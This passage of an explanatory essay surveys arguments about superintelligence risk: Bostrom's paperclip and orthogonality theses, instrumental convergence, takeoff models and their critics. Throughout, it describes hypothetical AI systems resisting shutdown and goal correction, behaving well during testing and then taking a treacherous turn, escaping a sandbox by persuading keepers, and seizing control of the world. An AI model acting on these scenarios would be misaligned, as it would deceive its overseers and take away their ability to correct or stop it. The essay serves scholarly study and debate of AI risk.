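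Bostrom placed "badly programmed superintelligence" fourth in his list of sudden extinctions, ranked roughly by probability, after the deliberate misuse of nanotechnology, nuclear war, and the shutdown of a computer simulation in which we might all be living. He considered a conventional war between humans and robots extremely unlikely. In his example, someone asks a superintelligence to solve a mathematical problem, and it turns all the matter in the solar system into a calculating device, killing the person who asked. Bostrom wrote that the designers had mistakenly raised a subgoal to the status of a "supergoal". They had made the answer the machine's final goal, although the person wanted it for the sake of something else, perhaps a safer bridge.

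### The paperclip machine

*Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Bostrom, 2003) uses paperclips as its example instead of the mathematical problem. A well-meaning team designing a superintelligence mistakenly gives it the top goal of making as many paperclips as possible. The superintelligence then turns first the earth and then more and more of space into paperclip factories.

Bostrom told the story in a few lines, but the steps are easy to fill in. The machine compares possible futures by counting the paperclips in each. At first it plans ordinary business improvements, such as cheaper wire and faster presses. But everything else matters to it only through its effect on the count. A human body contains about four grams of iron, enough for about four paperclips, and people also occupy land and use electricity that the factories could use. A future in which the machine leaves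 people alone therefore contains fewer paperclips than one in which it doesn't. The machine can choose the second future without hating anyone or malfunctioning. It may even know that its makers never wanted this, but it still compares futures only by their paperclips.

The owner of Wiener's bottle factory could stop production once he saw what was happening. The paperclip machine would "resist with all its might" any attempt to alter its goal, because a machine with a different goal would make fewer paperclips. Bostrom compared it to a true friend, who wants to go on caring about you and so would refuse a pill that made him want to hurt you. He offered this as reassurance, since it meant that a superintelligence with a friendly top goal would stay friendly. But it also means that designers who get the goal wrong may have no chance to correct it.

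Bostrom conceded that the argument may not apply to humans, who often have competing drives rather than a single top goal. He recommended giving a superintelligence an explicit top goal so that the argument would apply to it. In hindsight this is odd advice, because a badly chosen goal would also be permanent.

Bostrom also suggested that people could ask the machine to work out what they had meant, to guard against careless wording. Like Good's proviso about a docile machine, this works only if the machine already wants to do what they meant. He still concluded that people should build superintelligence, "with great care, as soon as possible". He argued that they would have to face its dangers eventually, and that a friendly superintelligence could protect them from advanced nanotechnology, whereas nanotechnology would not protect them from a hostile superintelligence. This argument fails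 if rushing makes people much more likely to give the machine a mistaken goal.

### Yudkowsky, Omohundro and the two institutes

In 2002 Bostrom complained that scholars had written more about the life-habits of the dung fly than about existential risks. Two small institutes began to change this. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught American writer on AI and another regular on the Extropian list, co-founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in 2000, at first to build a superintelligence. In *Creating Friendly AI* (2001) he argued that a machine would not develop goodwill towards humans by itself, so designers had to make goodwill its top goal. Bostrom cited an early version of this work in 2002 and a later one in 2003.

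Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute gave the subject a place in a major university from 2005. When Bostrom (2012) set out the whole argument in a philosophy journal, in *The Superintelligent Will*, he could cite manuscripts from the Singularity Institute and a technical report from his own institute, and he thanked colleagues at both for their comments.

Yudkowsky contributed a chapter to *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), which Bostrom edited with the astronomer Milan Ćirković. He wrote that an AI neither hates nor loves you, "but you are made out of atoms which it can use for something else". LessWrong Wiki's *Paperclip maximizer* recounts another of his examples, in which designers tell a machine to increase the number of smiles, as a stand-in for human happiness. The machine could rearrange every human face into a smile, or fill the galaxy with tiny smiling faces. This example illustrates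 the designers' problem better than paperclips do, because someone might well choose smiles as the supreme goal, while no one would choose paperclips on purpose.

The American computer scientist Steve Omohundro explained why a harmless goal could make a machine harmful. In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2008) argued that sufficiently advanced systems "of any design" would have certain drives, meaning "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". They would model their own workings and try to improve themselves. He expected almost all of them to protect their goals from modification, and he also described drives to avoid harm to themselves, acquire resources and use them efficiently. For example, a robot that only plays chess would resist anyone who tried to switch it off, because it can't win games while it is off.

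Bostrom called Omohundro's work pioneering but disliked the word "drive", which suggests an urge that willpower might resist. People file tax returns to avoid trouble that would interfere with their other plans, but nobody would say they have a drive to file them.

### The orthogonality thesis

Bostrom began his 2012 paper by arguing that people misjudge alien minds because they have only met human ones. He borrowed an example from Yudkowsky's chapter, the old science-fiction magazine covers that showed a bug-eyed monster carrying off a woman in a torn dress, as if a creature with a completely different evolutionary history would find her attractive. An AI could be even stranger, because evolution would at least have given the monster an interest in food and safety. A machine's only fundamental goal might be to count the grains of sand on Boracay, an island in the Philippines.

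Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that an agent's intelligence places almost no limit on which final goal it could have. A final goal is one that an agent pursues for its own sake. Bostrom defined intelligence as "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general".

Bostrom argues that a search for the best plan can serve any goal. A chess program, for example, assigns a number to each position and looks for moves that lead to high numbers. If a programmer reverses the sign of those numbers, the same search finds the fastest ways to lose, with the same skill as before.

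Bostrom allowed some exceptions to the thesis. A very simple system may not have enough memory for a complicated goal, and a machine that badly wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. More importantly, the thesis covers only what is possible, not how likely it is. It allows for a superintelligence that cares about human welfare as well as one that cares only about the digits of pi.

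Bostrom also warned that the pi machine would probably be easier to build than one that promotes human welfare, since a programmer can define a digit of pi in a few lines of code and no one can do the same for welfare. That was a reasonable guess about machines whose goals programmers write as code. It is less clearly right for today's language models, which developers train on human writing and then reward for responses that people prefer. This training makes some goals far more likely than others, although it doesn't guarantee the ones the developers want.

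### Would a more intelligent machine see what is right?

A machine could know what is right without caring about it. Many people first object that a machine that reasons better than people about everything else would also reason better about right and wrong, and would therefore behave better. Bostrom had accepted the first part of this objection in 2003, when he wrote that a superintelligence would surpass human thinkers in ethics to the extent that ethics is a matter of reasoning.

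The Scottish philosopher David Hume held that beliefs never move anyone to act without some desire. If he was right, even perfect knowledge of ethics would not change the paperclip machine's behaviour. *Orthogonality Analysis and Metaethics* describes the orthogonality thesis as related to Hume's view but narrower, because it concerns only intelligence and final goals and avoids the more loaded words "reason" and "morality".

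Bostrom did not want his thesis to depend on Hume, so he argued that it could hold even if some beliefs motivate action. The machine might have another desire strong enough to override those beliefs. It might be extremely intelligent without ever acquiring them. Or it might work so differently from a human mind that it has nothing we would recognise as a belief or a desire.

Bostrom applied the same reasoning to the claim that anyone who fully understood the moral facts would have to act on them. A machine might lack whatever faculty is needed for that understanding and still plan brilliantly. Derek Parfit, an English philosopher, had imagined a man who would always choose agony on a future Tuesday over the mildest pain on any other day, because he doesn't care about pain on future Tuesdays. Parfit thought this preference irrational. Bostrom replied that even if it is, the man could still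 be extremely good at getting what he wants.

Bostrom's definition of intelligence leaves out moral insight, but it covers the abilities that make a machine dangerous, so this reply is more than a trick of definition. A skilled con man understands his victim's hopes and fears very well and uses that understanding to rob her. To refute Bostrom, an objector would have to show that nothing could plan at a superhuman level without also being moved by moral reasons, which is much harder than showing that a truly wise being would be good.

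### Five means to almost any end

Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis offers a way to predict some of a superintelligence's behaviour even if it could want anything at all. It holds that attaining certain instrumental values, things that are useful as means, would raise an agent's chances of achieving its goal "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations", so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Bostrom named five: self-preservation, goal-content integrity (keeping one's present final goals), cognitive enhancement, technological perfection and resource acquisition.

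Any goal that extends into the future gives a machine a reason to preserve itself. The machine on Boracay can't count sand after someone switches it off, so it has a reason to prevent this even if it doesn't value its own existence. Good's 1970 story lacked this motive. But software can copy itself, so such a machine may not need to protect any particular body.

The agent would protect its goal, for the reason Bostrom had given in 2003, but he now added exceptions. In one, an agent might adopt a new final goal, such as keeping its promises, and let others inspect its code to confirm this, so that they would make deals with it. Dennett later argued that artificial agents are too invulnerable to make believable promises. But an agent that let others inspect its code might make more believable promises than any human can, though only if people could read its goals reliably.

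Better reasoning and technology help with most goals, but they take time and effort. An agent with good advisers may not need to be clever. The larva of the sea squirt swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself for life and then digests part of its brain. Bostrom thought cognitive enhancement would be most valuable to an agent with very ambitious goals and a chance of becoming the first superintelligence.

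In the most ambitious of his five arguments, Bostrom held that even a machine without rivals could have reason to acquire far more resources than it needs to run itself. He argued that advanced technology could turn almost any matter or energy into something useful and make more of it very easy to acquire. Once a machine can build a spacecraft that copies itself from raw materials, it needs to launch only one for the copies to eventually colonise a large part of the observable universe. Even a machine that cared only about its home planet could use the extra material to build defences around it. Agents that lack this technology, or that face equally powerful rivals, may find expansion not worth the effort.

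Bostrom concluded that a machine's good behaviour is weak evidence of good goals. A machine whose goal is to calculate digits of pi may cooperate with people as long as doing so produces the most digits. If it later predicted that destroying the human species would produce more, he wrote, "its behavior would instantly take a sinister turn". In his 2014 book, he called this possibility the treacherous turn.

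### Exactly one million paperclips

An obvious fix for the paperclip machine is to tell it to make exactly one million paperclips and then stop. Bostrom discussed this kind of goal in a footnote about 32 paperclips, and the same reasoning applies to a million.

Giving a machine a fixed number of paperclips to make does not limit what it may do to make sure it has made them. Suppose it assigns a value of 1 to a world with exactly one million good paperclips and 0 to any other world, and chooses whatever action has the highest expected value. After it makes the million, there is perhaps one chance in a million that it has miscounted or that one clip is faulty, so stopping has an expected value of 0.999999. If each further check finds and corrects half of the remaining errors, the chance of error after $n$ checks is $10^{-6} \times 2^{-n}$. This is about one in a billion after ten checks, but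 it never reaches zero, so another check always has a slightly higher expected value than stopping. The machine may therefore build better scales, then laboratories to test the scales, then defences against anyone who might steal a clip.

Telling the machine to "then stop" doesn't help until someone defines when the job is finished. A programmer could end the checking by telling the machine to stop once it is 99.9 per cent sure, but the goal would still treat every way of becoming that sure as equally good, including ways that involve taking over the factory next door. Bostrom's argument also assumes that further checks use up nothing the machine values. A machine that placed even a small value on saving electricity would stop fairly soon, but designers would then have to make sure it also valued everything else it might damage.

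### Agents that do not maximise

A machine might not maximise anything. People, for example, check the front door once or twice and then go to bed, without maximising the probability that it is locked. In *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), J. Dmitri Gallow raises the more basic doubt of whether an intelligent program would have to want anything. He observes that most technology performs its tasks without wanting anything, and a program might manage someone's finances or direct air traffic in the same way.

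Omohundro argued that self-improving systems would come to represent their goals as a utility function, a single scale on which they rank all outcomes, and would try to act like the perfectly rational agents of economic theory. A standard argument for this is that inconsistent agents lose money. Suppose someone is 60 per cent confident that it will rain tomorrow and also 60 per cent confident that it won't. She will pay 60p for a ticket worth £1 if it rains and another 60p for a ticket worth £1 if it doesn't. She spends £1.20 and gets back £1 whatever the weather.

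Bostrom did not find this kind of argument decisive. An agent that never meets a clever bookmaker, or refuses to bet, loses little by having inconsistent beliefs and avoids the work of putting them in order. So machines will not necessarily become perfect maximisers, which somewhat weakens the example of the million paperclips, since it depends on a perfect maximiser.

The argument is stronger for the other convergent means. A machine that plans only roughly and accepts a good enough result still has some reason to prevent anyone from switching it off halfway through a job, even if it has no reason to colonise the galaxy first. The argument doesn't apply to a machine with no goals, but Bostrom was writing about agents, and people have strong commercial reasons to build machines that pursue a goal over many steps without supervision.

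### How much convergence does decision theory support?

Gallow set these doubts aside, granted Bostrom's assumption that a superintelligence would have goals, and asked what would follow. He pointed out that Bostrom moves from the claim that certain things would be useful to have to the claim that agents are likely to pursue them. Being a billionaire would help Gallow achieve his goals, but he is not trying to become one, because he values the wealth less than the time it would take and might well fail. If someone's only goal is to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible, stopping to acquire resources would only delay them.

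To test the second claim, Gallow imagined a superintelligent agent called Sia whose desires are drawn at random from all possible desires. A desire here is a function that assigns a number to each way the world could be, with higher numbers for worlds Sia would like more. He asked whether perfect rationality would make her more likely than chance to choose certain kinds of action. With $n$ options, that means a probability above $1/n$, a much weaker requirement than being more likely than not.

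He found three such biases. Sia tends to avoid leaving things to chance. If she can have tea, coffee or a coin toss between them, she values the toss at the average of the two drinks, so she never prefers it to both. She also tends to preserve her desires, as Bostrom had predicted. And she tends to choose actions that give her more choices later. If one door leads to a single room and another to a corridor with three rooms, and each of the four rooms is equally likely to be her favourite, she will take the corridor three times out of four.

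Gallow found no such bias towards survival, cognitive enhancement, new technology or resources. He concluded that the biases he did find give at best weak support to Bostrom's view that catastrophe is the default outcome of building a superintelligence. Having more choices is not the same as having power, and a grab for power leaves more to chance because it may fail. In an online discussion of a draft, Gallow wrote that the biases towards having more choices and towards leaving less to chance pull in opposite directions when Sia considers seeking power, and that he had "no idea which of these biases will win out".

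Gallow's result depends heavily on drawing desires at random from all possible desires. A desire drawn this way is as likely to favour a particular arrangement of dust on Mars as a cure for cancer, and money wouldn't help satisfy most such desires. But companies build machines to earn profits, find drugs and prove theorems, and more money and computing power help with all of these. Bostrom claimed convergence for a wide range of goals, not for a random sample of all conceivable ones. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne similarly note that Gallow's result assumes total ignorance about the goals of AI systems. They also doubt that even a machine that seeks power would go as far as causing human extinction, since a state that wants power doesn't necessarily destroy all its rivals.

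Philosophers have also disputed the one convergent means on Bostrom's list that Gallow confirmed, which is keeping one's goals. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (2025), by Rhyss, Helena Ward and Jen Semler, argues that instrumental rationality does not require this. An agent that drops a goal never fails to pursue a goal it has, because after the change it no longer has the old one. This may show that dropping a goal is not irrational, but it is less reassuring about the paperclip machine. That machine predicts the effects of each option before choosing, so it would predict that changing its goal leads to fewer paperclips.

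The machine's chances of success may matter more than any of these points. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) argues that instrumental convergence predicts more about agents that have "a good shot at attaining absolute or near-absolute power". Gallow, for example, is reluctant to try to become a billionaire because the attempt would take years and probably fail. A machine that could take control of nearly everything, quickly and at little risk, would have far fewer reasons to hold back. Gallow objects that a drawback is just something an agent doesn't want, so no one can assume that drawbacks shrink as intelligence rises. But the risk of failure depends on the machine's abilities as well as its desires, and Bostrom's papers up to 2012 said little about how a machine would take control.

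## Bostrom's Superintelligence (2014): how a machine could gain control

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom tried to explain how a machine with goals unlike ours could gain enough power to achieve them. The publisher's description compares people to gorillas, whose fate now depends more on humans than on the gorillas themselves. Our fate would depend on a superintelligent machine in the same way, except that we get to act first.

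The book's central argument has five steps:

1. People could build a superintelligence, and there is more than one way to do it.
2. Once a machine reaches human level, it may become superintelligent very quickly.
3. The first superintelligence could therefore gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that it could take complete control of the world.
4. Its goals need not be ours, and almost any goal would give it reasons to protect itself and acquire resources.
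5. An existential catastrophe is therefore a plausible default outcome, meaning one that may well happen unless people find a way to prevent it.

Bostrom concluded that the outcome "could easily be one in which humanity quickly becomes extinct". The fourth step restates the orthogonality and instrumental convergence theses from his 2012 paper. The philosopher John Searle attacked this step, objecting that machines have no desires.

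The first step could happen through any of several technologies. According to Brundage (2015) in *Taking superintelligence seriously*, besides AI, Bostrom considered sped-up computer copies of human brains, genetic enhancement, brain–machine interfaces and networks of people and machines. Bostrom thought AI was the most plausible route, partly because people can copy and edit software and give it more memory, which they can't do with a brain.

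In the second step, Bostrom expected a rapid rise mainly because a human-level machine could help to improve itself, so progress might not even slow down at human level. He also cited estimates by the economist Robin Hanson that the economy doubled every 224,000 years among hunter-gatherers, every 909 years in farming societies and every 6.3 years in industrial ones. Another jump of similar size would cut the doubling time to about two weeks. Such growth curves were popular with writers on the singularity, but Bostrom put little weight on them.

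### The speed of a takeoff

In Bostrom's terms, a slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. During a slow takeoff people could pass laws and try out safeguards. During a fast one they would have only what they had prepared beforehand. He modelled the speed with a simple relation:

$$\frac{dI}{dt} = \frac{O}{R}$$

Here $I$ is the system's intelligence and $O$ is optimisation power, the effort going into making it more intelligent. $R$ is recalcitrance, or how hard the system is to improve. Wilks recounts Bostrom's comparison with a jigsaw puzzle, where recalcitrance is low at first, when the corners and edges go in quickly, then high, then low again when only a few pieces are left.

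Bostrom expected optimisation power to grow in two stages. First, a human-level machine would attract money and researchers. Later, the project might reach what he called the crossover, after which the system's own work produces most of the improvement. Each gain in intelligence would then add to the effort behind the next, as in Good's explosion. He also thought recalcitrance might be low, because developers could buy much more hardware, let the machine read the whole internet, or find one last insight that made everything else work. In *Why We Need Friendly AI*, Muehlhauser and Bostrom (2014) gave a "computing overhang" as one reason control could pass to machines suddenly. When the right software arrives, there may already be enough hardware to run it very fast or in many copies.

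A small calculation shows how much depends on recalcitrance. Suppose the system is past the crossover, so its optimisation power is proportional to its intelligence, which starts at 1. If recalcitrance stays constant, and the constants combine to 0.5 a year, then

$$\frac{dI}{dt} = 0.5\,I, \qquad I(t) = e^{0.5t}$$

Intelligence doubles every $\ln 2 / 0.5 \approx 1.4$ years. After ten years the system is about 148 times as intelligent as when it started, but the growth rate never jumps.

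Now suppose that recalcitrance falls as intelligence rises, so that a machine twice as intelligent finds each improvement half as hard. The growth rate then depends on the square of intelligence:

$$\frac{dI}{dt} = 0.5\,I^2, \qquad I(t) = \frac{1}{1 - 0.5t}$$

The first doubling takes a year, the second six months and the third three months, and the formula gives infinite intelligence after two years. No real machine could reach infinite intelligence. The infinity means growth keeps accelerating until something the equation leaves out, such as the supply of electricity, stops it. Yudkowsky had used the same kind of series in a 1996 essay, in which machines whose speed doubles every two years take over the research that makes them faster.

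Recalcitrance could also rise if the machine makes the easy improvements first. The table shows the system's intelligence in all three cases, again starting from 1.

| As the system becomes more intelligent, further improvement becomes | After 1 year | After 1.5 years | After 1.9 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| easier ($R$ proportional to $1/I$) | 2.00 | 4.00 | 20.00 |
| neither easier nor harder ($R$ constant) | 1.65 | 2.12 | 2.59 |
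| harder ($R$ proportional to $I$) | 1.50 | 1.75 | 1.95 |

The machine does its own research in every row, so self-improvement alone does not produce an explosion. The explosion in the first row comes entirely from the assumption that improvement gets easier as the machine gets smarter. Bostrom had no measurements to support this assumption.

### Doubts about a fast takeoff

Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 6* (2014), written for an online reading group on the book, restates in ten steps Bostrom's case for a fast takeoff and rejects it. One of her doubts concerns the crossover, the point at which a project contributes more to its own progress than the rest of the world does. Google already uses its own search engine, but if its staff spend 0.5 per cent of their working time searching, a search engine that is 10 per cent faster saves them only 0.05 per cent of their working time, and the next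 improvement arrives barely any sooner. Bostrom's chapter does not show that an AI project would grow large enough to reach the crossover.

The same discussion includes a reason to doubt the easy gains. If reading the internet is easy and makes a machine smarter, developers will presumably have had the machine do it long before it reaches human level. This later happened with language models, which learned from a large part of the public internet while they were still much less capable than people.

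Grace also looked for evidence that more effort brings faster progress. Public funding for renewable energy rose steeply around 1980, but many measures of progress in the technology hardly responded, and some followed almost straight lines. That is only one example. Brundage reports that the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio had a different doubt. He thought AI research might hit "a kind of wall" because the complexity of problems grows exponentially. Bengio suggested that human intelligence may face the same wall, which could explain why whales and elephants are not superintelligent despite their bigger brains. If he was right, takeoff would match the bottom row of the table or be slower.

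Wilks dismissed the equation as "decorative rather than quantitative mathematics" and suspected that Bostrom had modelled it on Ohm's law. He was right that nobody knows how to measure optimisation power or recalcitrance. The equation is still useful because it shows that anyone who predicts an explosion must explain why improvement would not get much harder. Bostrom offered some reasons and concluded that a fast or moderate takeoff was likely, though he could not rule out a slow one. His reasons show that a fast takeoff is possible but are too weak to show that it is likely.

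### From a lead to control of the world

The speed of takeoff matters for the third step because it determines how much of an advantage a small lead gives. Suppose one project is six months ahead of its nearest rival, and both grow as in the calculation above. With constant recalcitrance, the leader is always about 28 per cent more intelligent than the rival. With falling recalcitrance, the leader's intelligence reaches 20 after 1.9 years, when the rival's is about 3.3, so the leader is six times as intelligent and the gap is still growing. A project that completes its takeoff in a week would finish before a rival six months behind had begun.

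In a scenario Bostrom sketched, researchers build a system that becomes better than they are at designing AI, and it improves itself rapidly. It then plans in secret, perhaps after persuading someone to connect it to the internet, and acts openly only when people can no longer stop it. At first it can earn money, hire people, deceive them and break into their computers, so it doesn't need a robot army. In the end it forms what Bostrom called a singleton, a single decision-maker with no rival strong enough to oppose it.

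Only the United States had nuclear weapons between 1945 and 1949, but it did not use this military advantage to conquer the world. Bostrom thought a machine might be more likely to use such an advantage. A government has to persuade its own officials and soldiers to take part, and most people would not risk everything for a chance of ruling the world. A machine whose goal was to make as many paperclips as possible would not need to persuade anyone and would not be deterred by the risk.

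Hanson doubted that any project could get so far ahead. Brundage quotes his argument that intelligence is just a name for being good at many mental tasks, so "there's no one place to improve it", and that progress comes from many separate inventors. The best reply is that the leader could use everything its rivals publish while keeping its own discoveries secret. But it would still have to make most of the important discoveries itself, which is harder if there are as many as Hanson thinks.

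The philosopher Nicholas Agar (2016), in *Don't Worry about Superintelligence*, expected many AI systems to develop side by side and restrain the dangerous ones, much as communities restrain violent people. Wilks similarly asked why several superintelligences would fight until only one remained, when cooperation with equals seems a mark of intelligence. Both objections are strong if takeoff is slow, because rivals would have time to catch up, but not if one system completes its takeoff before the others begin. Machines might also cooperate with each other without including people.

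### Why a machine might pass every test

Bostrom thought a treacherous turn could defeat the precaution of testing a machine in isolation and releasing it only if it behaved well. In the passage reprinted as *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, he imagined that driverless trucks crash and military drones kill civilians, and better software then reduces the accidents. People learn that smarter AI is safer, which is true at the time. Researchers then test a more general system in a sandbox, a sealed computing environment, and it becomes more cooperative as it becomes more intelligent. They let it out, and when it is strong enough to win, it attacks "without warning or provocation".

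Bostrom argued that a machine with bad goals would behave well during testing because otherwise its makers would change it or switch it off. But he warned against assuming that such a machine must want to survive. If it expected its makers to give its successor similar goals, it might deliberately break down in a way that misled them into trusting the next design more.

The legal scholar John Danaher, in *Why AI Doomsayers are like Sceptical Theists and Why it Matters* (2015), compared this argument with a defence of belief in God. Some philosophers argue that God probably does not exist because so much suffering seems pointless, such as a deer dying unseen in a forest fire. Sceptical theists reply that people cannot judge whether it is pointless, since God may have reasons they cannot understand. Bostrom likewise argued that people cannot infer good goals from good behaviour, since the machine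 may have plans they cannot detect. Danaher thought that this either shows Bostrom's position to be absurd, because no test could ever show that a machine was safe, or gives people another reason to share his alarm.

The force of Danaher's dilemma depends on how well a treacherous machine can hide. Suppose people think there is a 10 per cent chance that a machine is treacherous. If a treacherous machine passes every test as reliably as a safe one, their estimate will still be 10 per cent after a thousand passes. But if it has a 20 per cent chance of giving itself away in each test, its chance of passing ten independent tests is $0.8^{10}$, or about 11 per cent. A machine that passes all ten then has about a 1.2 per cent chance of being treacherous.

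Agar expected such slips because machines acquire agency, the ability to form and carry out plans, by degrees. IBM's Watson could identify Christchurch as New Zealand's second-largest city but could not have planned a trip there. If a program that studies the causes of cancer somehow adopted the goal of giving people cancer, it would also have to know how people react when a computer suddenly recommends tobacco and sunbeds. Agar expected early machines to fail at such plans, so their programmers would notice and correct them. He thought people could educate machines morally as they become more capable, much as parents bring up children.

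Bostrom's story about the trucks is a direct reply to this. People correct the mistakes they can see, and their success makes them trust the next machine more. A correction might also make a machine less clumsy without removing its bad goal. Agar's hope therefore depends on how many machines try to deceive people and fail before one succeeds. There may be hundreds of failures to learn from if abilities improve slowly, but none if they improve suddenly. In *Superintelligence: Fears, Promises and Potentials* (2015), Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who was trying to build a general AI himself, proposed experimenting with systems below human level to find out when agents tend to turn on their makers. This would replace some of the speculation with data, although results from weak systems may not hold for strong ones.

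### Machines that do what people ask

A perverse instantiation satisfies the programmers' stated goal in a way they never intended. In one of Bostrom's examples, a machine's goal is to make its project's sponsor happy. At first it can only do this by giving useful answers, being charming and earning money. Eventually it works out that electrodes in the pleasure centres of the sponsor's brain would make him happier, and more reliably. Even if the machine behaved sincerely until then, hiding the idea until it is strong enough to act on it would still be a treacherous turn.

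Banning electrodes would rule out only one method. Bostrom gave the example of a machine whose goal is to make people smile, and which paralyses their faces into permanent smiles. If the programmers forbid it to interfere directly with facial muscles, it stimulates the part of the brain that controls them. *Superintelligence 12*, from the same reading group as Grace's post, compares perverse instantiation to the stories of genies and King Midas.

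In infrastructure profusion, a machine turns much of the accessible universe into equipment for achieving its goal. The paperclip machine does this, but Bostrom argued that a goal entirely inside the machine could have the same result. Suppose a machine's goal is to maximize its reward, which is a number in its memory, and it rewires itself to keep that number at the maximum. A power cut or a meteorite could still end the reward, so the machine has a reason to keep building power stations, spare copies of itself and defences as long as each addition makes the reward slightly safer.

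EA Forum's *Malignant AI failure mode* lists a third type of failure from the book, "mind crime", in which the victims are simulated people inside the computer. To predict human behaviour, a machine might simulate people in such detail that the simulations are conscious, make them suffer, and delete them once it has made its prediction.

Wilks complained that Bostrom never explained where a superintelligence's hostile values would come from. He suggested that it might revere humanity as its creator, as religious people revere God. But the machine in the sponsor example wants exactly what its makers told it to want and has no hostile values. Reverence might not help either if it led the machine to preserve its creators in conditions they would hate. Wilks also asked why a machine able to override its programming would keep the goals its makers gave it. Bostrom's answer was that it would use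 those same goals to decide whether to change them.

Goertzel made a better objection, that perverse instantiation is mainly a problem for machines that maximise an explicit formula. A different kind of machine might absorb complex human values by living and working with people, as children do, without anyone writing those values down. Goertzel conceded that such a machine could still learn the wrong lessons or take a treacherous turn. His objection weakens the example of the smiles, because a machine that had learned what people mean by "happy" would not confuse it with a facial expression, although it would also have to care about what they mean.

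### Limiting ability and shaping motivation

Bostrom called the task of preventing all this the control problem and divided the possible solutions into two groups. Capability control limits what the machine can do. Its makers might keep it in a "box" with no connection to the outside world, give it too little computing power to be dangerous, reward it for cooperating, or install alarms that shut it down if it does something suspicious. Motivation selection means trying to give the machine goals that would make it safe even if nothing held it back.

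Bostrom found weaknesses in every form of capability control. A machine in a box might generate radio signals by moving electrons around its own circuits, or talk its keeper into releasing it. One of his schemes proposed that the machine's makers hide the keys to future rewards somewhere safe, but Wilks thought the machine would be at least as good at finding them as a human hacker. A box that let nothing out would also be useless, since people build the machine for its answers. Bostrom therefore thought these methods could delay the problem but not solve it permanently.

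Later work on the off-switch supports Bostrom. Burden and colleagues describe a result by Nate Soares and others about machines that maximise a numerical score. Such a machine resists being switched off if that scores too low, and tries to make its operators switch it off if that scores too high. A designer can try to make the machine indifferent to being switched off, but then it has an incentive to take big risks and force a shutdown whenever they go badly.

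To shape the machine's motives, Bostrom considered giving it explicit rules, giving it very modest goals, or starting with a mind whose motives are already decent and making it more intelligent. He was most interested in having the machine work out for itself what people would want. In a proposal that Burden and colleagues quote, Yudkowsky wanted it to act on what people would wish for if they knew more, thought faster and were closer to their own ideals. This avoids having to write down human values, but Pacific Standard's *The Singularity Could Destroy Us All* points out that people would have only the machine's word that it had guessed correctly. Good's proviso that the machine be docile had the same weakness.

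Agar complained that Bostrom plays the part of the superintelligence in these chapters and always finds a way to win. He argued that this shows people probably could not stop a superintelligence that wanted them dead, but not that AI research is likely to produce one. He compared the control problem to making better batteries for electric cars. No one has the solution yet, but engineers can expect to find it by continuing the sort of work they already do. He contrasted this with going back in time to capture a live tyrannosaur, and said no one should start building cages for that.

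One difficulty with this comparison is that an engineer can measure the car's range by driving it, but if treacherous turns are possible, AI developers can't measure a machine's goals just by watching what it does. They can measure its abilities in much the same way as the car's range, but progress that makes machines more capable may not make their goals any better, and Agar's argument depends on it doing both.

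### Possible or probable?

Goertzel thought Bostrom repeatedly treated a possible disaster as a likely one. Even if almost any goal can in principle go with any level of intelligence, he wrote, classical thermodynamics also allows your head to reassemble itself into a three-headed robotic chicken. He argued that the machines people actually build will not be a random sample of all possible minds, because people will design them, teach them and work with them. Goertzel also accused Bostrom of hedging every sentence while leaving a strong impression of doom. For example, the book has a chapter called "Is the default outcome doom?" but none that asks the same question about utopia.

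Bostrom argues in the book's first chapter that the prospect would deserve "the utmost seriousness" even if its probability were only moderately small. In the interview *Letter from Utopia*, he said that one of his aims was to draw attention to an existential risk that people should take seriously. The book achieves that aim without showing that disaster is likely, and even a moderately small risk is a good reason to study the problem. But a risk of that size does not justify calling disaster the default. That would require some estimate of how often ordinary engineering would produce a machine with dangerous goals. Goertzel had no such estimate either, and he admitted that his own optimism rested on subjective probabilities.

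The neuroscientist Christof Koch took a similar middle position in Scientific American's *Will Artificial Intelligence Surpass Our Own?* (2015). He found it absurd to take for granted that a superintelligence could prevent asteroid impacts and spread throughout the universe, but he thought people should take the basic theory seriously. He wanted scientists to study human intelligence first to work out what abilities and goals a machine might have, though engineers may build the machine before the scientists finish.

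In his review, Brundage admired Bostrom's analysis of the control problem but found his policy proposals thin. Bostrom wanted society to slow the development of dangerous technologies and speed up protective ones, and he thought people should develop superintelligence only for the benefit of all humanity. Brundage found the first principle hard to disagree with but wrote that the book gives little idea of which technologies to slow down, or how. Bostrom also didn't explain how to get competing companies to invest in each other's success.

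Bostrom alarmed Goertzel with his most concrete suggestion, that an international project to build a safe superintelligence might have to isolate its scientists from the rest of the world. In principle, Bostrom wrote, the project could employ a single scientist while all of humanity had a say in its aims. The Ethiopian writer Hruy Tsegaye told Goertzel that this was "the highway to tyranny", because whoever had guns and money would control the few people in charge. Goertzel preferred open-source development, although he accepted that it would also give the code to people with bad aims.

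Bostrom returned to policy in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn, 2018), which identified features that would make the politics of superintelligence unusual and derived from them considerations that deserve extra weight. This partly answers Brundage, but a government that accepted all of these considerations would still have to decide which projects to permit and how to enforce its decision.

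## Chalmers and the philosophers' debate over an intelligence explosion

In Bostrom's equation, an intelligence explosion depends on how hard each improvement is to find. The Australian philosopher David Chalmers had identified the same weak point in *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010), four years before *Superintelligence*. He set out Good's idea that a machine cleverer than people could design one cleverer still as an argument with numbered premises, so anyone who rejected the conclusion would have to say which premise was false.

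Chalmers was already well known for his work on consciousness. He had first thought about an intelligence explosion in the early 1990s, as a graduate student in Hofstadter's AI laboratory at Indiana University, and he learned the word "singularity" from Yudkowsky's website in 1997. He complained that academics had largely ignored Good's article and left the subject to internet forums, popular books and the Singularity Institute's workshops. Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, called Chalmers's own paper, published in the *Journal of Consciousness Studies*, the first comprehensive philosophical analysis of the singularity in a respected philosophy journal. Dennett was less pleased that the idea had become respectable. In his 2015 essay for Edge, he listed Chalmers with Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking among the "illustrious converts" who made it hard to dismiss.

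### Three premises

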